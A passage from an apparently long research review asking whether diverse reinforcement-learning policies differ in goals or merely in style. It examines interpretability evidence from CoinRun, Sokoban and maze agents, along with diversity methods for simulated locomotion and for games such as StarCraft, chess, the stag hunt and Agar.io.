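In one experiment, the agent could hand control to an expert that had learned to find coins anywhere, and a trained helper decided when to do so. A helper that saw the game's image called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. A helper that saw only the activations in the agent's next-to-last layer called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without one. This second helper seemed to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins were,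 whether or not a coin was present.

This evidence is indirect because Trinh and colleagues neither trained a probe to find the coin nor edited any activations. Earlier layers may also contain information that the next-to-last layer lacks. The helper performed very well by calling near ledges, so it may have had little need for information about the coin.

Other results suggest that the coin slightly affects what agents do. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed it a little less often than they would have if it were invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), another study of the game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. If the coin attracts an agent even slightly, some part of the agent's network must respond to it. However, these agents were trained separately from the one that Trinh and colleagues studied, so they may differ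 from it.

None of these results suggests that the agent prefers to avoid the coin. An agent that avoided coins should collect fewer than the baseline, not more. The CoinRun agent may well have the end of the level as a goal, but if it can't detect the coin, running past it isn't evidence that it prefers the end of the level to the coin. The maze network's choices are better evidence of such a preference, because that network does detect cheese.

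### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

Internal evidence can also separate a policy's strategy from its goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent whose designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead.

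Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal activations to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it, if ever. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the game's board, so the probes were not simply computing the answers themselves. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans the probes decoded became more accurate.

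They then edited these plans in levels with a short and a long route. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the desired direction to the activations at the start of the long one. With these edits in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time. With random weights of similar size, it still did so 27.8 per cent of the time, so such edits need a control. In levels where a box could take either route, the success rate was 80.6 per cent with the probe's weights and 4.1 per cent with random ones. The successful edits changed the agent's strategy but not its goal, because every box still ended up on a target.

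Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plans in a similar agent without using probes. The agent's network has channels for each direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave it in that direction. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on a probe. For boxes, the figures were closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

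The network builds a plan with weights that extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths remain, the one with higher values suppresses the other. In one level with two equally good paths, the weights slightly favoured down over right, which settled the tie.

This is much like the difference between mice A and B. If their networks worked this way, a researcher might find that they differed in the weights that break ties but not in how they tracked the cheese, which would be direct evidence that going up first is a style.

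The network usually chooses shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. Its path channels do not record a path's length, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Because the training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, an observer inferring a reward from behaviour might instead conclude that the agent dislikes long paths.

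Four other networks trained from different random seeds had the same main mechanisms. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 also enabled the original network, trained on 10 by 10 boards, to solve a 40 by 40 level. Its difficulty with that level therefore reflected a limit of its planning and was not evidence of a different goal.

### Detecting goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to estimate how goal-directed a policy is. One version compares two ways in which a policy π could have arisen. Someone could have picked it at random, or picked a reward function at random and then found a policy that is near-optimal for it. If both are equally likely beforehand, the score is

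G(π) = p/(1 − p),

where p is the classifier's probability that the policy came from a reward function. If p is 0.8, the score is 4, meaning that π is four times as likely to arise from a reward function as from random choice. Another version compares policies for sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, with policies for rewards in general.

In small artificial environments, the most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was how often it stayed in place, since goal-directed policies did so less. Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving feedback on one, ten or all of the word fragments in each answer. A classifier trained on the models' activations on one set of problems could rank models trained on another set by how sparse their feedback had been. Sparse feedback is only an analogy for sparse rewards, so this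 result may show only that such feedback leaves recognisable traces.

The score also doesn't identify the goal. Mice A, B and C are all optimal for the same reward on the training grid, so high scores would not show which of them seeks the corner.

### Misleading edits and missing goals

Editing a network's activations can test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, but edits can mislead too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common editing methods often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect behaviour, but an edit may activate a pathway that is normally dormant. A mouse controlled by the edited network might then walk to a cell for reasons unrelated to how it normally finds cheese.

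Grant and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping edited activations closer to their natural range. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes editing parts of the activations that vary almost independently, so that new combinations of them still look natural. Mini and colleagues' swaps between mazes carry less of this risk than the high value they set by hand, because the swapped activations came from real mazes, though their combination with the rest of the network's activations may have been new.

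An edit that doesn't change behavior is also hard to interpret, because a network may store the same information in several places. Arghal and colleagues used probes to read the target's approximate position from a language model. Patching a single layer did not change the model's actions, but patching all layers at once could.

The other main objection is that a probe can find only what its designer thought to look for, so a researcher who never considers the corner will not train a probe for it. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network instead of testing for a fixed list of concepts, but they could not interpret 21 of the channels. The method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* divides activations into parts without a predefined list of concepts, though someone still has to work out what each part represents.

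Researchers can also compare two policies by searching their networks for differences, which Barez and colleagues call model diffing. They warn that a feature that seems to exist in only one network may be present in the other in a different form. Even a real difference may not concern goals. If a feature appeared only in mouse C's network, a researcher would still have to edit it and see whether C went somewhere else.

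## What differs between diverse locomotion policies

Researchers often test methods for producing diverse policies on simulated bodies that walk, run or hop, such as a two-legged "cheetah", a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Zahavy and colleagues chose such tasks because they expected diverse near-optimal policies there to have different gaits. This expectation is reasonable, but they assumed that the policies would differ in style and did not set out to test it.

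### Thousands of gaits for one robot

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. The gaits came from an evolutionary search in a simulator, not reinforcement learning, which scored each gait by how far it carried the robot in a set direction in five seconds. To get variety, the search grouped gaits by the share of time each leg touched the ground, rounded to the nearest quarter, and kept the best gait it found in each group. Six legs with five possible values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible groups.

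They then damaged a real robot. A program picked a promising gait from the collection, tried it, revised its predictions for similar gaits, and repeated this until it found one that reached at least 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait. When the legs were damaged, this typically took about a minute and eight tries. The table gives speeds in metres per second.

| Condition of the robot | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait the program found (median) |
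|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot and its program together kept moving forward by changing gait, so the gaits were different means to the same end. But a single gait is a fixed, repeating signal to the motors, and it stays the same if a leg breaks. Like James's iron filings, it never changes its path, so by the definition of a goal it doesn't have one, not even moving forward. Two of these gaits can't have rival goals, because only the program that chooses between them adapts.

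Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with eight joints. Its collection held one posture for each small square the hand could reach, and the search selected for postures that bent all the joints about equally. The researchers gave the arm a task only after building this collection. It had to drop a ball into a bin with some of its joints broken or out of line. The program chose postures by their distance from the bin and usually succeeded in under 30 seconds. The different postures were still only means, because the program would use whichever one suited its target, though they resemble different outcomes more than different gaits do, since each put the hand in a different place.

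### A task reward and a bonus for difference

A policy trained by reinforcement learning responds to the state of its body, so it could have a goal of its own. Most studies of diverse locomotion give each policy a task reward and a bonus for differing from the others.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained a cheetah to reach a target location, and a walker and a hopper to move forward at a set speed. Their method, SMERL, gives a policy DIAYN's bonus for being recognisable, but only while the policy's return is within a set margin of the best return that ordinary training achieved.

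The 2021 method of Zahavy and colleagues required policies to earn at least 90 per cent of the best task reward. Their walkers stood on both legs, on either leg or with legs spread, and walked with high knees or with one leg lifted. A simulated dog learned several ways to stand on three legs, whereas every dog trained without a diversity bonus kept all four on the ground. The researchers judged the variety only by eye because they doubted that any single score could measure it.

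Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, trained all the policies together. The first policy receives only the task reward and sets the standard for the others. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), which restates the rule, explains that training gives more weight to the task when a policy falls below the required fraction and more to diversity when it is above. The bonus for policy i is

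φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where φ lists features of the current state and action, such as the positions and velocities of the joints, ψᵢ is the policy's long-run average of those features, and ψⱼ is the average for the policy most similar to it.

Suppose one feature is the height of the left foot, and policy 2 holds that foot 0.2 metres higher on average than policy 1. Policy 2's bonus includes 0.2 times the foot's current height, so the policy can increase its bonus by lifting the foot further. On the historical account of goals, the two policies have different goals, because policy 1's training selected only for standing, while policy 2's also selected for lifting the foot. This is true on that account even if a person watching them would call the difference one of style.

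A second version of the bonus limits how different the policies become. It multiplies the expression by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest policy and ℓ₀ is the target distance. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance and 0 at the target. At twice the target distance it is −7, so the policy earns more by becoming less distinctive.

In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) train policies one after another, switching between a task reward and a novelty reward instead of adding the two. If the earlier policies would have been unlikely to take the actions in an episode, the new policy receives only the task reward for that episode. Otherwise it receives only the novelty reward. Once every episode is different enough, the new policy learns from the task reward alone, but it would lose that reward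 if it returned to an earlier gait.

Zhou and colleagues' cheetahs scored 0.359 on a standard measure of population diversity, compared with 0.033 for ordinary training repeated from different starting points. Their humanoids scored 0.999, but ordinary training reached 0.965, so the measure hardly separated the two methods. They also found that other methods often produced very similar behaviour even when they scored above zero.

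Fu and colleagues compared humanoids by their joint torques, the turning forces that move the limbs. The average difference within a set of four was 0.71 for one version of their method and 0.53 for both another version and Zhou and colleagues' method. Because torques describe how a body moves itself rather than where it goes, this score could not have shown a difference in goal.

| Study | Task reward | How the study assessed difference | Test in changed conditions |
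|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | Distance forward | Time each leg spends on the ground | Damage to a real robot |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reaching a place or keeping a set speed | Whether a classifier can recognise the policy from the states it visits | Obstacles, pushes and motor failure |
| Zahavy and colleagues, 2021 | Standing or walking | By eye | None reported |
| Zahavy and colleagues, 2022 | Standing or walking | Average positions and velocities of joints, and by eye | Altered bodies and motor failure |
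| Zhou and colleagues | Standard locomotion rewards | Diversity score, and by eye | None reported |
| Fu and colleagues | Standard humanoid reward | Joint torques | None reported |

### How much room a rival goal has

The best argument that these policies differ only in style is that the task reward limits which goals they can pursue. Suppose the reward is forward speed, and the best policy runs at full speed for all 1,000 steps of an episode. A policy that must get at least 90 per cent of that reward can stand still for at most 100 steps, or run backwards at full speed for at most 50. If its goal were to stay near the start or reach a place behind it, it could hardly pursue that goal and still meet the threshold. But it can lift its knees without losing any reward, as long as it doesn't slow down.

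A near-optimality requirement therefore excludes most outcomes that compete with moving forward, but leaves open how the policy moves its body. It excludes fewer outcomes as the required fraction of the optimal reward falls. At 50 per cent, a policy could run backwards for a quarter of the episode. Fu and colleagues set no minimum and accept strategies that earn less reward, so this argument doesn't apply to their humanoids.

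The task also matters. A reward for standing depends on body height, so a walker might drift left or right throughout the episode without losing reward. Two such walkers would end up in different places, and we could not tell from the near-optimality requirement whether either was trying to get there.

The requirement also can't exclude a goal that coincides with moving forward in training, as the corner coincides with the cheese for mouse C. A policy might keep its speed up, or it might keep its legs moving at a certain rate, which produces the same speed on a flat floor. Both would earn the full reward. A policy's observations limit which goals it could have. The policies in the 2021 experiments observed the positions and velocities of their joints, so they couldn't see a distant landmark and head for it, but they had all the information needed to keep their legs moving at a fixed rate.

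### What damage and obstacles show

Kumar and colleagues first trained six policies to cross an empty square to a target. The policies took distinct paths, while nearly all the paths from ordinary training ran straight to the target. If an obstacle blocks the straight path, one of the others will still reach the target, so the paths are different strategies for the same goal, like the routes of mice A and B.

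They then trained sets of five policies for the cheetah, walker and hopper, and changed the conditions by adding an obstacle, pushing a joint for a few steps or temporarily switching off some motors. They ran each policy once, kept the one with the highest return and tested it five more times. The chosen policies usually did at least as well as policies from ordinary training, but every method failed under the largest changes. The table gives the returns of the five cheetah policies under pushes of increasing force, where numbers closer to zero are better.

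| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |

Policy 5 was the best without a push but the second worst at a force of 300, while policy 3 was the worst without a push but the best at 500, so having several gaits to choose from helps. Policy 3 also did better at 500 than at 300, which suggests that the individual figures are noisy.

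These results show that the gaits can replace one another as ways of reaching the target. They provide less evidence about each policy's goal, because the researchers chose between policies by their task return. If policy 4 had a different goal, the procedure would just have dropped it. Its return of −1,239 doesn't show whether the cheetah fell over, stopped or ran somewhere else, and only running somewhere else would hint at a different goal.

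The theory behind the method is consistent with this. Kumar and colleagues prove their guarantee for new environments whose best policy was already near-optimal in training and moves the same way in training and in the new environment. The guarantee therefore covers cases where some gait in the set still works unchanged, so no single policy has to find a new way to reach its goal.

Zahavy and colleagues (2022) tested their policies similarly. They ran each of ten policies for ten episodes in a changed environment, then tested the best one for 40 more. When the changes were large, the selected policy got 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task. This is good evidence that variety makes a set of policies more robust, but it doesn't test the policies' goals, because the researchers measured only task reward and ignored the policies that weren't selected.

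A more informative test would follow one policy through the change. If a walker is pushed and regains its old speed by taking different steps, it has achieved the same outcome in a different way, which is what the definition of a goal requires. If every policy in the set does this, they share that goal as far as this test can show.

### DIAYN's skills without a task

The argument from near-optimality doesn't apply to *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), because its policies were trained without a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) rewarded each policy, or skill, only for being recognisable to a classifier. The cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line.

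Some of these skills would have scored well on a task they were not trained for. Gangwani, Peng and Zhou (2020) saw the same effect with a different diversity reward in *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity*. They set the task reward to zero at every step, and their simulated hoppers and walkers still learned to hop and walk. A policy may therefore move forward only because doing so distinguishes it from other policies, so forward movement alone is weak evidence that forward progress is its goal.

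A classifier can also tell skills apart when they don't differ in any way a person would care about. Two skills that stand still with knees bent at slightly different angles can earn the same maximum reward as two that run in opposite directions, provided the classifier can reliably distinguish the angles. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough, so they also reward random actions. A skill that moves erratically has to keep to states far from those of other skills to remain recognisable.

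Diversity rewards do not always produce large differences. When Zahavy and colleagues trained walkers without a task reward, older diversity rewards produced static poses that reminded them of yoga. When they added their own bonus for distance, the results included crawling, kneeling backwards and a kind of flick-flack. The static poses were visibly different from one another, but they show that a body can satisfy a diversity reward without going anywhere.

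The three accounts of goals treat DIAYN's skills differently. On the historical account, training selected for being recognisable, and running backwards was a means to that. The skills seem to meet Butlin's condition that learning must respond to how actions change later rewards. In one experiment, they started in a narrow hallway, where the classifier could not tell them apart, and learned to walk through to a room where it could. Their training history fits the description that all the skills share the goal of being recognisable, but it also fits the description that each has its own goal of being recognised as skill 1, skill 2 and so on.

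The dispositional account gives a different answer, because a finished skill doesn't receive the classifier's output. Replacing the classifier with one that recognised the skill by other signs wouldn't change how the skill behaves. Any goal it has in this sense must be something it can detect, such as moving backwards at a certain speed. There is some reason to expect the skill to persist in such behaviour, because during training it had to stay recognisable despite disturbances from its own random actions. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this to make skills robust to other disturbances too.

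Their obstacle experiments don't settle the matter. A separate controller, trained on a task reward, chose a skill for the cheetah every ten steps. The cheetah learned to clear hurdles, but the controller was using the skills as means, much as Cully and colleagues' program used gaits. To test the backwards-running skill, a researcher would have to leave it switched on, block the cheetah's way or push the cheetah over, and see whether it went back to running backwards.

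On the representational account, the answer depends on what the label does inside the network. A single network produces all the skills, taking the label and the state of the body as inputs. The label might lead the network to represent a speed or posture and steer towards it, or it might just select a pattern of joint movements. Probes and edits like those used on the maze and Sokoban networks could help distinguish these possibilities, but the study included no analysis of the network's internals.

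Inferring a reward from behaviour doesn't help distinguish goals from strategies either, since in theory every such skill is optimal for some reward. "Style" is also the wrong word for how these skills differ as a group, because they don't share a task. A cheetah running forwards and one running backwards bring about different outcomes, so they can reasonably be said to have different goals. The same isn't true of two cheetahs standing with slightly different knee angles, unless someone can show that each returns to its own angles after being disturbed.

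### A reward for the task and a reward for the style

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, tried to separate goal from style by inferring a reward for each. They assume that demonstrator i maximises

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ,

where R₀ is a task reward that all demonstrators share, Sᵢ is a reward for that demonstrator's style, and αᵢ is a weight that the researchers set beforehand. Two tennis players both want to win, for example, but one likes to rush to the net after serving.

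Neural networks represent R₀ and each Sᵢ. The method alternates between adjusting the rewards to distinguish a demonstrator's behaviour from that of a policy trained to imitate the demonstrator, and training the policy to earn more of the combined reward. A penalty proportional to αᵢ and to the size of the style reward favours putting whatever the demonstrators have in common into R₀.

They tested it on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, with a reward of minus the pendulum's angle from upright, and moving a hopper forward, with its speed as the reward. For demonstrations, they trained policies on the task reward plus a diversity bonus, either DIAYN's or one for taking different actions from the other policies. They kept 20 styles for the pendulum, many of which leaned at a characteristic angle, and two for the hopper, hopping and crawling.

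The table shows how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones. The baseline is an existing method that learns one undivided reward. For the style rewards, Chen and colleagues trained this baseline on each style separately.

| Correlation with the true reward | Chen and colleagues | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task reward, hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Style rewards, pendulum (average of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
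| Style reward, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Style reward, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The pendulum's task reward improved greatly. Its correlation with the true reward rose from 0.51 to 0.998, which increased the share of variation explained from 26 per cent to nearly all of it. For the hopper, the share rose from 79 to 89 per cent. The evidence on the pendulum's style rewards is weaker, because the difference was significant at p = 0.043 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.086 in a two-sided one. Still, 16 of the 20 style rewards were highest for the style they were meant to describe.

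Chen and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm that played table tennis. Ten students moved the arm by hand to teach it the push, slice and topspin strokes on both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. It returned 90 per cent with topspin, its best stroke. The inferred task reward averaged 1.476 for the original demonstrations, in which the ball landed on the other side, and 1.284 for copies the researchers altered to make the return fail.

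This is the only locomotion study here that gives separate numbers for task and style, but much of what it seems to find was built into its design. The simulated demonstrators had trained on a task reward plus a weighted bonus, which is the form of reward that the method fits. The high correlations show that the method can separate the two parts of such a sum, but not that policies in general have rewards of this form.

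The method also received a label for every demonstration, such as whether an episode came from the crawler or the hopper, so it did not have to infer that there were two styles. In the table tennis experiment, the researchers assigned the strokes, so a slice reflected an instruction and not the student's preference. They also saved only demonstrations in which the ball was returned successfully, so no student could show that they cared more about the slice than about the return.

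The penalty matters most for the question of goals, because it favours a shared task even when there is none. Suppose one mouse wants only the top-left corner and another only the bottom-right. Their rewards for the two corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the penalty is on the squares of the style rewards, the split with the smallest penalty has a shared reward of (0.5, 0.5) and style rewards of (0.5, −0.5) for the first mouse and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second. The formula then describes the mice as doing the same task in different styles, although they want opposite things.

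The style rewards in this example are as large as the task reward. Chen and colleagues report that the task reward was larger for the pendulum, which supports their reading. But the leaning pendulums also show that a "style" can involve a real loss of task reward. A pendulum that leans by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, loses 0.05 of task reward per step, or 50 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Judged by the task reward it gives up, leaning is more than a way of breaking ties. The policy leans anyway because its training included a bonus that made up the loss.

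A stronger test would use the inferred R₀ and style reward for hopping to predict how much speed the hopper would give up before it started to crawl. Researchers could then lower a ceiling over part of the track and see whether the hopper switched at the predicted loss of speed. This would only work if the hopper could crawl, and a policy trained only to hop may not be able to. They could also test the method on demonstrators with known, conflicting goals and see whether the style rewards grew large enough to reveal the conflict.

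### What remains untested

Most differences between policies that had to stay near-optimal on a forward-speed reward are probably stylistic, because the reward left little room for anything else. This is an inference from how the policies were trained, and it is weaker for standing tasks and for humanoids with no minimum return. The damage tests support the inference for sets of gaits, but no study here checked whether two individual policies favoured different outcomes when those outcomes conflicted.

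A slope would provide a simple test of whether two walking policies have different goals. Suppose two walkers both move at 1 metre per second on a flat floor by taking two half-metre strides each second. Uphill, their strides shorten to 0.4 metres. A walker that keeps its speed has to take 2.5 strides per second, while one that keeps its rhythm slows to 0.8 metres per second. If both can walk faster uphill when they have to, and each can sense its own speed, the difference would suggest that one maintains a speed and the other a rhythm. This difference could appear even if the walkers looked identical in training, while a walker with high knees and one with low knees could both keep their speed.

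Better methods for producing varied policies would not remove the need to check whether those policies still head the same way on a hill. A method that measures only how the feet touch the ground will select for varied footfall, and policies can score high on that measure whether or not they would head in different directions.

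## What differs between diverse game-playing policies

Two policies for the same game could have different goals more easily than two walking policies could, because games offer more outcomes that a policy might favour. A walker rewarded only for moving forward has few alternatives, but a StarCraft player can win quickly or keep every soldier alive, and a hunter can share a catch or take all of it. Some researchers train every policy to win the same game, while others change the reward between policies, and the two kinds of study give different answers about whether the policies' goals differ.

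### Different ways to win

Fu and colleagues trained football teams on a shared reward for scoring and for reaching checkpoints on the way to the goal. They describe six strategies in the smallest task, where three attackers faced one defender and a goalkeeper. In one, all the attackers join in and distract the defender. In another, the "one-two", a player passes, runs past the defender and gets the ball back. The researchers describe four strategies in each of two tasks with eleven players a side, a counter-attack and a corner kick.

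They also trained small armies in the strategy game StarCraft. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) did the same in *DGPO* and also used two Atari games. DGPO trains one network to play in several ways, depending on a label, and rewards each way of playing for being easy to tell apart from the one most like it.

| Game | What varied | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Football | Which players had the ball, and in what order | Passing routes in winning episodes, and by eye |
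| StarCraft, Fu and colleagues | Where on the map the soldiers fought | Maps of soldiers' positions, and the spread of states visited |
| StarCraft, three marines | Attacking head-on, or shooting and retreating with an upward or downward drift | By eye, from the marines' paths |
| Pong | Whether the paddle waits at the top or bottom | A diversity score, and by eye |
| Boxing | The side from which the boxer attacks | A diversity score, and by eye |

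In Pong, waiting at the bottom of the screen is a style rather than a goal, by the definition used for the mice. The game tests this because the paddle can't both stay at the bottom and hit a ball that arrives at the top. The policy waits there only until the ball is near, so it leaves the bottom whenever staying would conflict with returning the ball.

The StarCraft policies of Fu and colleagues won between 97 and 100 per cent of their battles on average, wherever they fought. A policy that prioritised holding a particular corner over winning would probably have lost more often. The case of the three marines is less certain. Retreating between shots limits the damage they take, so the policy that retreats might favour keeping its marines alive, while the head-on policy might favour killing the enemy. Both would win on the training map. A researcher could distinguish these goals with a battle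 that the marines can win only by losing one marine.

The football routes are better described as strategies than as styles, because a pass is a means of scoring. Fu and colleagues counted the routes by listing which attacker was nearest the ball at each moment of an episode, leaving out the moments when the ball was between players, and removing repeats. They treated two policies as different if their sequences differed. In the smallest task, four policies from ordinary training with different random seeds used 2.7 routes on average, compared with 3.0 for the researchers' own method. Their method's advantage was larger in the counter-attack, where it found 3.0 or 3.3 routes, depending on the version, and ordinary training found 1.7.

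This count includes only episodes that the team won. If a team had been trying to do something other than score, the episodes it didn't win would have revealed the most about its goal, and there were many of these. In the corner-kick task, the first policy won 78 per cent of its episodes and the fourth won 31 per cent. In the smallest task, the fourth policy won 64 per cent, with a standard deviation of 45 points. With three training runs, that is roughly what we would see if two runs nearly always won and the third rarely did. The demand for novelty most likely left the later teams with worse strategies, but we can't tell from the win rates what the losing teams were trying to do.

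### Chess players with a second aim

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of chess players based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The players differ in whether they castle kingside or queenside, in their pawn structures and in the moves they prefer in common openings. The best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, which means an expected score of about 54 per cent against it. Choosing a suitable player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points, which means an expected score of about 57 per cent.

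Chess gives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. A win in 80 moves therefore earns the same reward as a win in 30, so a player in a winning position can act on other preferences without lowering its reward, as long as it still wins.

Only one player on the team, player 0, trained on the result alone. The others received

λ × (reward for the result) + (1 − λ) × (diversity reward),

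where the diversity reward is the 2022 walkers' bonus for differing from the most similar policy, applied here to the squares that the pieces occupy and to castling rights.

These players use the diversity reward when they choose a move, whereas DIAYN's classifier had no role in how a skill acted after training. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible continuations and estimates the result of each. In the diverse team, the search scores each continuation by a weighted average of its expected result and its expected diversity reward. If λ is 0.9, the expected result has a weight of 0.9 and the diversity reward has a weight of 0.1. A move with an expected result of 0.50 and no diversity reward then scores 0.45, while a move with an expected result of 0.45 and a diversity reward of 0.6 scores 0.465. The player chooses the second move and gives up some of its chance of winning.

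On the representational account, such a player has a second goal, because it represents unusual positions as valuable and searches for ways to reach them. How much this goal matters depends on λ and on how close the player's distance from its most similar teammate is to the target. At the target distance, the bonus is zero and the player searches only for a good result.

The puzzles in the study come close to testing this. Zahavy and colleagues collected positions that people can solve but chess programs find hard. The team of diverse players solved more of them than AlphaZero because different players solved different puzzles. A player that misses a winning move may have overlooked it or preferred a more distinctive one. Setting λ to 1 during the search, while leaving the network unchanged, would help distinguish these cases. If the player then finds the win, its preference for distinctive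 moves had been preventing it from doing so. This would not remove every effect of the diversity reward, because training has also shaped which moves the player considers first.

### Partners who fail together

In cooperative games, two policies can each play excellently with their own partners and still fail when paired with each other. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow kitchen and earn a point for passing each other without colliding. One pair of cooks has learned to keep left and another to keep right. Both pairs always earn the point, but a cook from one pair always collides with a cook from the other, even though all four have the same goal.

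A convention, such as keeping left, is one of several good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains why training produces conventions. Policies trained only with each other settle on one of many optimal solutions and come to rely on a partner who behaves in exactly that way, so they do badly with unfamiliar partners.

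Some methods for training varied partners measure how different two policies are by how little reward they get together. The two cooks who collide would get the highest possible score on this measure, although they differ only in which side they keep to. Success together also doesn't show that two policies share a goal. A cook who wants to serve soup and a cook who only likes carrying plates could work together very well as long as there are plates to carry.

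As with the two medical AIs, new information should show whether the cooks collide because their goals differ. If both want to pass, and each can learn which side the other keeps to and change sides, they will soon stop colliding. But cooks without memory will keep colliding whatever their goals.

### Stag or hare

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses payoffs such as 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets −10.

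If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, the stag is worth 4p − 10(1 − p) and the hare is worth 3p + (1 − p). The stag is the better choice only if p exceeds 11/12. Suppose each hunter starts training with a random probability of choosing the stag. If both start below 11/12, each learns to choose it less often, and they end up hunting hares. The chance that both start below 11/12 is (11/12)², or 84 per cent, so ordinary training leads them to hunt the stag at most 16 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues prove this bound for the general case.

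One way to find the stag strategy is to train many pairs of policies, each with randomly altered payoffs, and then test the resulting policies in the original game. If the four payoffs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the chance of finding the strategy is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ after N attempts, or 99.4 per cent after ten.

Hare hunters and stag hunters catch different animals, but both may want as much food as possible. Hunting hares is the best response to a partner who hunts hares. A hunter would show a preference for hares only if it kept hunting them with a partner it knew would hunt stag, earning 3 instead of 4.

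Tang and colleagues trained an agent that can make this kind of switch. In their game Monster-Hunt, two agents on a 5 by 5 grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and earn 2 for eating an apple. The researchers trained partners under eight altered rewards, used half of these partners to train an adaptive agent with memory, and tested it with the other half.

| Events per game | Partner that seeks joint hunts | Partner that only eats apples |
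|---|---|---|
| Joint catches | 20.9 | 2.7 |
| Apples the adaptive agent ate | 3.3 | 13.6 |
| Times it met the monster alone | 0.4 | 2.2 |

This agent pursues either apples or the monster, depending on which its partner makes rewarding, so both are means. An observer who saw it only with the apple-eating partner might have mistaken it for another policy that just eats apples. This test is one of the few in the literature on diverse game policies that change the circumstances and record what the policy then pursues. But the agent was trained specifically to adapt, so the result is weak evidence about whether the eight original partners would have switched.

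### After fine-tuning on the original reward

Tang and colleagues take the best policies found under an altered reward and train them further (fine-tune them) on the original reward. A policy might keep the altered goal through fine-tuning, as Brown and Young's maze agents kept favouring objects from earlier training.

Players of the online game Agar.io steer cells that grow by eating smaller cells. In the researchers' version, two agents can hunt small computer-controlled cells alone or surround them together, but the larger agent can also eat its partner. The altered rewards changed how much an agent earned for eating its partner and how much of its reward it shared.

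In the standard version of the game, where agents are penalized for losing mass, the best altered reward had them share everything. In the version Tang and colleagues call aggressive, losing mass carries no penalty, and the best altered reward gave no bonus for eating the partner.

| | Reward in the original game | Joint hunts | Solo hunts | Attacks on partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
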